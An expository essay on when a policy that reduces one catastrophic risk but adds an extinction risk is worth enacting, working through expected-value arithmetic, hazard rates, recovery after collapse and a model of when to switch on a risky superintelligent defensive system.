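# Irreversibility and extinction risk: when a policy that reduces one catastrophic risk and adds another is worth enacting

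## What the question is and the terms it needs

Some policies that protect people against one catastrophe expose them to another. Research on dangerous viruses can speed up vaccine development but can also let a virus escape from the laboratory, and a project to cool the climate could do damage of its own. Governments regularly weigh such dangers against each other, sometimes choose badly, and correct themselves later. The choice is harder when one possible outcome is human extinction, because nobody could correct that. Philosophers, economists, lawyers and risk analysts disagree about how much extra weight, if any, the permanence of extinction deserves.

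Suppose engineers can build a defensive system that would permanently end the threat of bioweapons and nuclear war, but has some chance of killing everyone on the day they switch it on. Binder (2021) analyzes this kind of choice in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, where the system is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. Binder notes that the same structure occurs in biology, where a new capability might raise the danger for a while but lower it permanently, and in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate.

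Building the system might kill everyone, but so might leaving it unbuilt, because people would go on living with the bioweapons and the warheads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this point about AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories" and objects to the popular comparison with Russian roulette, because a roulette player who puts down the gun is safe. He prefers the comparison with a patient who has advanced heart disease and is in danger with or without surgery. Without it, the patient can expect to live a few more months, with a chance of dying that is small on any one day but accumulates. Surgery carries a much higher chance of immediate death, but offers many healthy years if it succeeds.

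The comparison with surgery fits individual people better than it fits humanity. Bostrom is writing about the interests of people now alive, nearly all of whom will die within decades if nothing changes. Humanity would have about a million years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, as the philosopher Toby Ord told Andy Fitch in an interview for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. The case for operating therefore depends on how long the patient would otherwise live.

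In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make a similar complaint about their own field. They object to models of dangerous technology in which "stagnation is perfectly safe", because stagnation also carries risk if any risky technology already exists. In *The Risks of Stagnation*, Aschenbrenner goes further and says that growth leads to safety. That claim needs a separate argument, because growth could be more dangerous than stagnation even if stagnation is dangerous.

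### Extinction and other catastrophes

Extinction here means the death of all humans with no successors. The definition mentions successors because, as Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if our descendants evolved into a different species or other intelligent and sentient beings took our place. Greaves adds that human life will eventually end whatever anyone does, so the concern is early extinction.

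An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defined the term this broadly from the start, and Greaves gives examples other than extinction. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level, with technological civilisation never returning. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. In both cases humanity survives, possibly for as long as it would have otherwise.

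A recoverable catastrophe may kill billions but leaves survivors who could rebuild. Bostrom's 2002 examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade. Even a terrible disaster can fall far short of extinction. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, observe that people live scattered over the planet, some go months without outside contact, and some have several years of stored food. To cause extinction, a disaster has to kill everyone or stop the survivors from ever recovering.

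The death toll is thus a poor guide to which kind of catastrophe has happened. In a thought experiment that Bostrom (2013) quotes at length in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. He believed the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps a billion years and only the 100% war rules out everything people might do in that time.

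Parfit's ranking depends on the surviving 1% recovering. Bostrom cautiously supports this assumption in his 2013 article. He expects a collapsed civilisation to rebuild eventually unless there is a particular reason it could not. Such a reason might be the loss of a resource needed for recovery, or an unforgettable discovery that lets tiny groups bring civilisation down again. If such a reason existed, the 99% war would itself be an existential catastrophe.

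It can also be hard to tell which kind has occurred. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself impossible to overthrow, while its subjects still reasonably hope it will fall. Extinction leaves much less room for doubt. A new intelligent species might evolve in our place, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and it might not care about anything we have reason to value.

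### Expected value

The standard way to compare risky options is by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Give a future without existential catastrophe a score of 100 and extinction a score of 0. As an invented example, suppose that leaving the standing danger alone carries a 10% chance of extinction over all future time, and that the defensive system has a 4% chance of killing everyone and otherwise removes every danger. Leaving the danger alone has an expected value of 0.90 × 100 = 90, and building the system has an expected value of 0.96 × 100 = 96, so building it is the better option by this measure.

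That sum used two quantities. The survival probability, P, is the chance that no existential catastrophe ever happens, given a policy. The value given survival, K, is how good the future is expected to be if none happens. With catastrophe scored at zero, expected value is P × K. Here K was 100 either way, so the option with the higher P had the higher expected value. A policy can also change K, and then we need a break-even calculation to find how much added risk the better future could offset.

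The 10% and the 4% are degrees of confidence that the available evidence supports. They cannot be frequencies, since humanity has never gone extinct. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was physically impossible, but Bostrom still counted the test as the first man-made existential risk in his 2002 paper, because a decision must be based on what people can rule out when they make it.

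Very small probability estimates need particular care. In a 2013 article, Bostrom draws on work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg to note that the chance of a fatal flaw in an analysis may exceed the chance of the disaster it assesses. Suppose an analysis puts the chance that the defensive system kills everyone at one in a billion. If the analysis has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being badly wrong, and the system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone in that case, the possible flaw alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate.

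### Risk that accumulates and risk that comes once

Ongoing risks are usually stated as a hazard rate, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. The British government's 2006 Stern Review, on the economics of climate change, used an extinction probability of 0.1% a year in its calculations, which Bostrom's 2013 article converts to 9.5% over a century. The total is slightly below 10% because each year's risk applies only if humanity has survived the years before it.

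Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate added up over all future time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in an earlier version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, write the survival probability as

P = e^(−X),

where e is about 2.718. X is a sum of rates and can exceed 1, so it should not be read as a probability. At a constant 0.1% a year the running total reaches 0.1 after a century, 1 after a thousand years and 10 after ten thousand. The chances of having survived to those dates are about 90%, 37% and one in 22,000. With no end date the total grows without limit and P is zero. If the hazard rate instead fell smoothly by half every century, X would never pass 0.145 or so, and P would settle near 87%.

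Long-run survival thus requires the hazard rate to fall towards zero fast enough that its total over time stays finite. Inaction carries risk because a world that stays at a constant level of man-made danger, however slight, eventually suffers a catastrophe.

"Eventually" may be a very long time, though. Humanity has survived natural hazards for some 2,000 centuries. Ord argues in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) that the risk from them could hardly be as high as 1% a century, because the chance of surviving that long would then be about two in a billion. He puts the natural risk at one in 10,000 per century. If nature were the only threat, the engineers could leave their system unbuilt and be safe for as far ahead as people plan. The case for a dangerous remedy therefore has to rest on man-made hazards. Humanity's long survival is little evidence that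 those risks are low, because nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist for almost all of that time. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that typical estimates of total existential risk for this century ran from 10% to 20%, but conceded that they relied heavily on subjective judgement.

A state risk is a danger that continues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. Asteroids and a stand-off between nuclear powers are examples. A transition risk is a one-time risk from moving between conditions, such as the risk from switching on the defensive system. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2025 slides for *Existential Risk and Growth* give the examples of a frontier virology laboratory and building an AI whose effects are immediate and unknown.

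Every extra year in a dangerous state adds to the state risk. A transition risk does not build up in this way. It may shrink if people use the time to make the step safer, or stay the same if they do not. The online entry *State vs step risk*, which calls transition risk "step risk", therefore finds no general presumption for or against postponing a transition. People who switch on the defensive system accept a transition risk in order to end a state risk. If they wait in the hope of a safer switch, they remain exposed to the state risk.

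Bostrom's 2013 article compares humanity's present condition to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on its launch pad for years and drift in space for far longer, but in mid-air it is burning fuel it will soon run out of. If it throttles back to hover, it will stay up for a while and then crash, so the better course is to burn fuel faster and reach space. A reader who thinks our present condition is more like the launch pad will draw the opposite lesson.

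### What makes extinction irreversible

People who call extinction irreversible can mean several different things by it, and each bears on the choice at a different point.

People who stress that extinction is irreversible may mean that all later value is lost. Bostrom's 2013 article cautiously estimates that a billion people at a time, over the billion years Earth may stay habitable, would amount to 10^16 lives of normal length. An expected-value comparison already includes the size of this loss as the difference between K and zero, so adding a further penalty for it would count the loss twice. The claim is also open to dispute. Greaves notes that premature extinction may not seem enormously bad to people who count only the interests of those who already exist, who give strong priority to preventing suffering, or who think humans do other species more harm than good. They can accept that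 extinction is permanent without thinking that its permanence makes it so terrible.

Or they may mean that nobody is left to learn from the mistake. Societies learned to handle industrial hazards partly through accidents such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. For existential risks, Bostrom wrote in 2002, "There is no opportunity to learn from errors." Ord told Fitch that a scientist might want a thousand trials and ten failures to pin down a risk of about 1%, but here a single failure is too many. So this kind of irreversibility affects our knowledge of the probabilities more than it affects the stakes, and any institution that waits for an accident before it acts will act too late. This irreversibility comes in degrees, since people can learn something from milder events. Small meteor impacts, for example, help scientists estimate the chance of a large one.

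In the remaining sense, damage is irreversible when no later choice can repair it. If the engineers hold off this year, they can still build the system next year, provided humanity survives until then, but if they build it and it kills everyone, no one can reconsider. Bostrom's 2013 article argues that our present ideas about what is valuable may well be confused, which gives us a reason to preserve our ability to revise them and steer the future accordingly. Economists and lawyers define irreversibility more exactly, based on the value of waiting.

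A loss can have some of these features without the others. If a fire destroys an original Picasso, nobody can bring the painting back, but nearly all other value survives and museums learn to install better sprinklers. An irreversible loss is therefore not always a large one. Under a permanent tyranny, plenty of people are left to understand what went wrong, but they have no power to fix it.

### Two opposite errors

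It is a mistake to treat irreversibility as a reason to reject any policy that adds to the probability of extinction, however much risk the policy removes. In the example above, this rule would block a 4% risk and leave a 10% risk in place. Applied consistently, it would also forbid leaving the danger alone, so no option would be permissible. In a 2013 article, Bostrom finds a related fault in maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Because extinction is possible whatever we do, people following maximin would assume it is coming and choose whatever is most enjoyable until then. Ord, who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, warned Fitch that institutions that believe they can never fail even once might overreach and diminish humanity's potential in a different way.

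A better objection to adding risk does not depend on permanence. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, holds that there is a moral reason against imposing a risk on people, which is stronger when they have not consented and when someone else benefits. The defensive system would impose a risk on everyone alive, and hardly any of them would have agreed to it. But Knutsson also thinks it right to drive a badly injured person to hospital faster than usual, at slightly greater risk to pedestrians, and stresses that measures against one risk can increase another. On this view, the engineers need a stronger justification than a slightly better average, though they might have one.

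The opposite error is to ignore irreversibility and treat extinction as one more very large disaster. Suppose that, in a world of 8 billion people, a policy replaces a 2% chance of a war that would kill 99% of them with a 1% chance of extinction. Expected deaths fall from about 158 million to 80 million, so the policy looks excellent by that measure. But the war would leave 80 million survivors. If they could rebuild, the policy would replace a 2% chance of a recoverable catastrophe with a 1% chance of losing every later generation, and anyone who gives those generations much weight should reject it. If they could not rebuild, the war would also be an existential catastrophe, and the policy would halve the chance of one.

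## How the sums work when a policy removes one risk and adds another

### When both risks are of extinction

Suppose an engineered virus has a 3% chance of wiping out humanity. A programme of defensive research would cut that to 1%, but it has a 0.5% chance of releasing something equally deadly itself. To survive with the programme in place, humanity has to escape both dangers. If they are independent, so that learning whether one would strike doesn't change the probability of the other, we multiply the chances of escaping each. The programme then raises the probability of survival from 97% to 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.5%.

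To find the break-even risk, write a₁ for the old risk without the policy, a₂ for the old risk with it, and b for the new risk. The two options are equally good when (1 − a₂)(1 − b) = 1 − a₁, which gives

b = (a₁ − a₂) / (1 − a₂).

Here the break-even added risk is 0.02 / 0.99, or about 2.02%. It is slightly more than the two percentage points the programme takes off the old risk, because the new danger makes no difference in the 1% of cases where the old one kills everyone anyway. We can ignore this and simply subtract when the risks are small, but not when they are large. A policy that cut a risk from 60% to 20% would break even at an added risk of 50%, while subtraction would give 40%.

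The same multiplication extends to the other threats humanity faces. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) treats the chance of surviving any number of independent threats as the product of the chances of surviving each one, so ten threats of 1% each leave a survival probability of about 90%. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving all the dangers that the research programme does not affect. Its overall chance of survival is then 48.5% without the programme and about 49.3% with it. The gain is half as large as before, but the ranking of the two options and the break-even risk stay the same, because both chances are multiplied by the same 50%.

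For a similar reason, the permanence of extinction makes the choice matter more but does not change which option is better. If survival scores 100 and extinction scores 0, doing nothing, with its 3% risk of extinction, scores 97, and going ahead with the programme, with its 1.5% risk, scores 98.5. If extinction instead scores −1,000, as a heavy extra penalty for irreversible loss, the two options score about 67 and 84. The programme is still better, and its break-even risk is still about 2%, because the penalty applies to the risk of extinction under both options. All this assumes that the future would be equally good under both options if humanity survived.

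### When the two risks are connected

Independence is often a poor assumption. The general formula for survival is 1 − a₂ − b + (the chance that both dangers would strike). If the two could never strike together, the research programme would give a survival probability of exactly 98.5%. If the new danger would strike only in worlds where the old one would have killed everyone anyway, survival would be 99%. For fixed probabilities, a positive correlation between two extinction risks therefore raises the chance of survival, because there are more worlds in which both dangers would strike and fewer in which only one would. The break-even risk lies between 2% and 3%, depending on how much the dangers overlap.

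A more worrying connection arises when one event makes another more lethal. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction even if neither would have done so alone. Their smaller example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway at an airport congested with flights diverted because of a terrorist attack elsewhere.

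An interaction like this can change whether the research programme is worth enacting. Suppose the programme, if it does not kill everyone, has a 10% chance of causing an accident that badly weakens hospitals and governments. After such an accident, the engineered virus has a 20% chance of wiping out humanity instead of 1%. The chance of escaping the virus is now 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.971. Multiplying by 0.995, the chance that the programme does not kill everyone immediately, gives a survival probability of 96.6%, which is lower than the 97% without the programme. Counting only the 0.5% chance of immediate extinction would miss most of the harm.

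### When one of the catastrophes is recoverable

Permanence no longer cancels out of the comparison when only one of the two disasters is permanent. For example, a world of 8 billion people might face a 10% chance of a catastrophe that would kill 1 billion. A policy would cut that chance to 5% but add a 0.2% chance of extinction. The policy is good if measured by the expected deaths of people now alive. It averts 50 million expected deaths (5% × 1 billion) and adds 16 million (0.2% × 8 billion), a net reduction of 34 million.

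To see what it does to the survival probability, we also need the chance that the survivors of the catastrophe never recover. Call this r, and suppose it is 2%. When the risks are small, the chance of an existential catastrophe is approximately

c × r + x,

where c is the chance of the recoverable catastrophe and x is the chance of reaching extinction or some other permanent loss without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides total existential risk in the same way, and points out that x can include a gradual, permanent loss of power with no great disaster along the way. In our example, the total without the policy is 10% × 2% = 0.2%. With the policy it is 5% × 2% + 0.2% = 0.3%. The policy saves 34 million lives in expectation and raises the chance of an existential catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point.

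Adding one percentage point of extinction risk lowers the probability of survival as much as adding 1/r points of risk of the recoverable catastrophe, which is 50 points when r is 2%. The policy removes only 25 points of catastrophe risk for each point of extinction risk it adds, so it lowers the probability of survival overall. It would leave that probability unchanged if it added 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk instead of 0.2, or if r were 4%.

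Extinction would kill eight times as many people as the catastrophe, so someone who counts only present deaths would treat one point of extinction risk as equal to eight points of catastrophe risk. They should accept this policy, which removes 25 points of catastrophe risk for each point of extinction risk it adds. Most people care about both present and future lives and would give a figure between 8 and 50. Let F be the value of everything that would come after the present generation, measured in present lives. The policy adds an expected loss of 0.2% × (8 billion + F) and removes an expected loss of 5% × (1 billion + 2% × F). These are equal when F is 34 billion. Anyone who thinks losing the whole future would be worse than 34 billion deaths, a little over four times the present population, should reject the policy.

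In the reverse case, a government considers banning a line of virus research. The ban would remove a 0.2% chance of extinction, but it would also slow medical progress and raise the chance of an ordinary pandemic that kills a billion people from 5% to 10%. On balance, expected deaths would rise by 34 million, and the chance of an existential catastrophe would fall by 0.1 percentage points. People who rejected the first policy for the sake of later generations should support this one, though many will find that harder, because more people alive today would be expected to die for the sake of people who do not exist yet. Anyone who would reject both policies must be relying on something other than these totals, which might be Knutsson's view that imposing a risk on people needs a special justification.

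It may also be possible to avoid the trade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate the probability that a given danger causes extinction by multiplying the chance that it causes a catastrophe, the chance that the catastrophe becomes global, and the chance that a global catastrophe causes extinction. Halving any factor halves the product. In our example, better preparation for rebuilding might cut r from 2% to 1%. That would lower the existential risk from the catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, as much as halving the chance of the catastrophe would, and add no new extinction risk, but it would not save the billion people who die in the catastrophe itself.

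### Parfit's comparison

Parfit's view that the 100% war is much further from the 99% war than the 99% war is from peace raises the same problem. We can now say when he is right. With a present population of N, going from peace to the 99% war costs 0.99N lives plus r × F, the share of the future that is lost if the survivors never recover. Going from the 99% war to the 100% war costs another 0.01N lives plus the rest of the future, (1 − r) × F. The second gap is larger when

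(1 − 2r) × F > 0.98N.

Parfit claims that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war. If the survivors would certainly recover, he needs only the modest premise that, in a world of 8 billion people, the whole future is worth more than about 7.8 billion present lives. If they have a 50% chance or more of never recovering, he is wrong however valuable the future is, because the 99% war already destroys at least half of the expected value at stake.

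The exchange rate also limits how much worse the 100% war can be than the 99% war. It can be at most 1/r times as bad, where r is the chance that the 99% war permanently ends civilisation. If r is 2%, extinction is at most 50 times worse. Rendall, writing on the badness of extinction, quotes an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse", which is roughly Bostrom's 10^16 future lives divided by the 8 billion people who would die. That estimate requires r to be no more than one in a million, and nobody has evidence for that much confidence.

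Parfit expected most people to disagree with him. Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) on British and American adults and Oxford students. They asked participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two.

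In the British sample, only 50 of the 213 people who reached the second question agreed with Parfit that the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. Other participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth they read that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long future that was better than today in every way. The researchers also gave the first and last versions to people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who agreed with Parfit.

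| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes later. The zebra and sterility versions support this, since both make the immediate suffering less vivid, although the effect of the sterility version in the American sample fell just short of statistical significance. But participants who read the plain version weren't told whether the surviving 20% would rebuild, and those who doubted it had a good reason to disagree with Parfit. In the version with the very good future,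 participants were told both that humanity recovers and that the world afterwards is wonderful, so we cannot tell how much of the jump came from each.

People's priorities do not seem to follow this kind of arithmetic. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and the median Chinese participant at 15%. Their median thresholds for making prevention society's highest priority were 30% and 40%, respectively. In one experiment, first considering a risk to a city of a million people lowered American participants' threshold for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not lead them to give preventing extinction more priority over healthcare or education. A short course in expected-value reasoning did not change their priorities either.

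### Would the survivors recover?

So the result depends heavily on r, which nobody has measured. Its value reflects both whether the survivors of a disaster would die out and whether their descendants would rebuild.

The evidence on whether a collapse would lead directly to extinction is fairly reassuring. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez estimates how likely disasters of increasing severity are to cause extinction within about a generation. She finds it exceedingly unlikely if half the population dies and infrastructure survives, very unlikely if 90% die in something like a nuclear winter, and still fairly unlikely if 99.99% die, which would leave 800,000 people. She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. Survivors could live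 for a while on stored food and other leftover supplies, and many of the more than a billion subsistence farmers could feed themselves without modern industry. As evidence against survival, Rodriguez cites expeditions such as Franklin's in the Arctic, whose fit and well-equipped members died in places where local people lived comfortably.

Rodriguez's most striking argument supposes that 8 million survivors live in 800 separate groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is only about one in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, it is 45%. Rodriguez warns that these figures are too low if the groups' fates are correlated. If one cause, such as a failure of the climate, decided the fate of every group at once, the chance of extinction would be 99% however people divided themselves up. Correlation raises the chance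 of extinction here, but lowered it for the two extinction risks, because humanity has to escape every threat but needs only one group to survive a collapse.

There is much less agreement about rebuilding. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation*, drafted in 2019 and 2020 and published more than two years later, Rodriguez assumes the survivors fall back to hunting and gathering. She estimates that recovery would take between a century and tens of thousands of years. She compares that with the rate at which natural disasters might cause human extinction, which she takes to be one in 870,000 a year, and gets a 97% to 99.99% chance of recovery. But she counts only extinction as failure, assuming that people who last long enough will rebuild. She now thinks the estimate is too optimistic, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult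 for hundreds of thousands of years.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports that the one-in-870,000 figure comes from the long survival of the genus *Homo*. It also reports a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that this record does not reflect how natural threats would interact with the fragile systems of a modern civilisation. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with later threats.

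Jehn (2024), in *How long until recovery after collapse?*, estimates that going from hunting and gathering to modern industry would take about 5,000 years under good conditions, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. He is much less sure that it would happen at all. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, which Rodriguez takes as a sign that it would arise again. Jehn draws the opposite conclusion from the roughly 200,000 years in which modern humans mostly did without it. Both could be right if farming depends on a stable, warm climate. The chance of recovery would then depend on how the catastrophe, or the emissions before it, changed the climate. Industry is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution began only once, in Britain, and historians still disagree about why.

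The next civilisation would also start with less fuel, because we have already burned much of the coal that is easy to reach. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch, says people could "maybe" industrialise without fossil fuels, "but it would be extremely difficult", according to the Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch*. Survivors would have some advantages over their ancestors, such as refined metal in the ruins, machines to take apart, and books.

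Optimists also point to past recoveries. A Happier World, a video series based on William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, notes that Europe's population recovered within two centuries of the Black Death and Hiroshima's within a decade of the atomic bomb. But Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, and no known disaster has killed more than 20% of the world's population. *Irrecoverable collapse* argues from recent work in population economics that populations do not automatically recover after a disaster. If technological progress needs a large population, a small one might survive for a very long time without advancing technologically. Losing 99.9% of future lives in this way would be almost as bad as extinction.

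Even after a full recovery, humanity might have a lower chance of flourishing than it had before. A comment on *Fruit picking as an existential risk* separates this chance from the chance of recovering. The rebuilt world might have crueller politics, or might have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons again. Partly for such reasons, one reader of Rodriguez's draft put the loss of humanity's long-term potential from such catastrophes at around 10%. In an expected-value calculation, a certain loss of 10% of the future counts the same as a 10% chance of losing all of it, so this estimate amounts to an r of 10% and an exchange rate of only 10.

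We cannot use these figures directly in the earlier example, because Rodriguez and Jehn start from a collapse of civilisation, and a disaster that killed one person in eight might not cause one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that losing 10% of the population would probably not permanently change humanity's course. If one such disaster in five led to a global collapse, and one collapse in ten were permanent, r would be the 2% we assumed. If only one disaster in twenty led to collapse, r would be 0.5% and the exchange rate would be 200. The more confident we are of recovery, the worse the policy that adds 0.2% of extinction risk looks. It improves the survival probability only if r is above 4%, which would be a very pessimistic estimate for a disaster of this size. For a war that killed 99% of people, r might well be higher than 4%.

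People can also change r. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge to speed up rebuilding, and cites the Svalbard seed vault, which holds over a million samples, as an existing safeguard.

### Might other intelligent life replace us?

The sums so far treat extinction as the loss of the entire future. Someone might object that another intelligent species could evolve and build its own civilisation. If there were a 50% chance of this, and that species' future were worth as much as ours, the expected loss from extinction would be half what we assumed.

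When both risks are of extinction, the possibility that a new species could replace humans usually changes nothing, because it reduces the loss equally on both sides. The exception is when one extinction would leave less life for a new species to evolve from, as with a disaster that sterilises the planet's surface compared with a virus that kills only humans and spares the other apes. The possibility can matter more when the policy trades a recoverable catastrophe against extinction. If it halves the loss from extinction, and survivors who never rebuild still keep a new species from emerging, the exchange rate for the long-term future falls from 50 to 25. The policy in our example offers a rate of exactly 25, so its effect on the long-term future would be neutral and the 34 million lives saved would determine whether it is worth enacting. If the survivors die out, a new species could replace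 them too, and the exchange rate returns to 50.

The chance of replacement depends on how hard intelligence is to evolve, and we have only one example. About 66 million years passed between the extinction of the dinosaurs and the appearance of humans. If a successor took twice that long on average, and the Earth stayed habitable for another billion years, the chance that none would appear would be e^(−1000/132), or about one in 2,000. But our own past would include a success however rare successes were, because otherwise we would not exist to observe it. If the average wait is really 10 billion years, the chance of a successor falls to about 10%. A successor that shared none of our values, the possibility Bostrom raised, would do little to make up for the loss.

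## Taking a one-time risk to end a yearly one

The engineers who can build the defensive system must decide whether and when to switch it on. If waiting makes the system safer but prolongs the danger it is meant to end, Binder's 2021 model gives the switch-on date with the best chance of human survival.

### When to stop waiting

In the model, the engineers can switch on the system at any time. If it works, humanity is permanently safe from every danger. If it fails, everyone dies. Until they switch it on, humanity faces a background hazard rate of d a year. Let S(t) be the probability that humanity survives without the system until date t, and p(t) the probability that the system works if the engineers switch it on then. Humanity's chance of reaching safety is S(t) × p(t).

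Waiting lowers S and raises p. S shrinks at the proportional rate d, so the product keeps growing as long as p grows proportionally faster than that. The engineers should therefore wait while

p′(t) / p(t) > d,

where p′ is the yearly increase in p, and act once the two sides are equal. If p is 80% and will rise by one percentage point over the next year, its proportional growth is 1.25%. They should wait if d is 1% and act if d is 2%.

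To turn this rule into an acceptable level of risk, we need to know how quickly the system gets safer. Binder supposes that the deployment risk, q = 1 − p, falls at a constant proportional rate of r a year. (This r has nothing to do with the chance that survivors never recover.) Another year of waiting then removes about r × q of deployment risk. It costs d × (1 − q), the chance that humanity dies that year when the system would have worked. The gain equals the cost when

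q = d / (r + d).

When d is 0.1% and r is 10%, the acceptable risk is about 1%. If the system has a 5% chance of killing everyone, another year of work cuts that chance by about 0.5 percentage points, while the delay adds less than 0.1 points of risk, so waiting is clearly better. At a 1% chance, the reduction and the added risk are both about 0.1 points. If d is 1%, with r unchanged, the acceptable risk rises to about 9%.

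If the starting risk is 50%, the engineers need 39 years to reduce it to 1%, and the background hazard has a 3.8% chance of killing everyone during that time. Waiting gives humanity about a 95% chance of reaching safety, compared with 50% if the engineers act immediately, and most of the remaining risk comes from the wait.

The acceptable risk depends as much on r as on d:

| Background hazard per year (d) | Deployment risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 100% a year (continuous rate) |
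|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Slow progress on safety is a reason to accept more risk, because waiting reduces the risk by less. If nature were the only threat, d would be about one in a million a year by Ord's estimate, and with r at 10% the engineers should accept a risk of only about one in 100,000.

It is hard to estimate r. The economist Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces risk. In an illustrative scenario in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a year of safety research cuts the danger from each later AI model to about 36% of what it would have been. That corresponds to an r of roughly 100%, ten times Binder's figure, and would lower the acceptable risk from 1% to 0.1%. But Gan chose the number to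 match other people's judgements about AI risk, so it doesn't establish what r is.

Whether to delay depends on how quickly the one-time risk of deploying superintelligence is falling, as well as on how large it is compared with the yearly risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risk. This is a reasonable first guess, but there is no reason to wait if nobody can reduce the deployment risk, however large it is. Waiting may be worthwhile even when that risk is small, if it is falling quickly.

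Open Philanthropy's *Differential technological development* compares the extinction risk that each year of delay in AI adds with the risk it removes. It uses a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, in which the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 points from advanced AI. Spreading the other 14 points evenly from 2015 to 2100 gives about 0.16 points a year. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year of research would remove 0.125 points on average, which is less than the other dangers add. On these figures, it would be safer for AI to arrive sooner.

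Binder's formula gives a slightly different answer. If research lowers the risk by a constant proportion each year, it lowers it by more in the early years than on average, and by about 0.17 percentage points in the first. The acceptable risk is then 4.5%. Research would bring the risk down to that level in about three years, so a short delay is best. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the survey's estimates, and small changes to them would reverse either conclusion.

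### If the hazard never falls

Under a constant hazard, S eventually falls to zero, so a system with even a 1% chance of working gives humanity a better chance of lasting safety than no system. The same holds for any hazard that stays above some fixed minimum. The engineers may still have reason to wait, since they may be able to improve the system first. But if they cannot make it any safer, r is zero and, under the formula, they should act now at any risk short of certain death.

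Even a perfect system is not worth waiting for once the chance of surviving the wait falls below the chance that the system would work today. If d is 0.1%, that happens after 693 years for a system with a 50% chance of working today, and after about 4,600 years for one with a 1% chance.

Few people would accept a 99% chance of immediate extinction to escape a hazard of 0.1% a year. One reason they would disagree with Binder's model is that it gives no value to anything that happens before humanity reaches safety. At that hazard rate, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, which surely have some value. If success would give humanity a million years, a 1% chance of success is worth 10,000 expected years, so the gamble still looks good when measured in expected years. But if success would give only 10,000 years, the system would need a 10% chance of working to match the 1,000 years humanity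 can expect without it.

The result also fails if the hazard would decline without the system. If it halved every century from 0.1% a year, humanity would have the 87% chance of lasting survival found earlier, so using a system with more than a 13% chance of killing everyone would be worse than never using one. But if the engineers can cut the deployment risk by 10% a year, starting from 50%, the decline would only lengthen their wait from about 39 years to 42.

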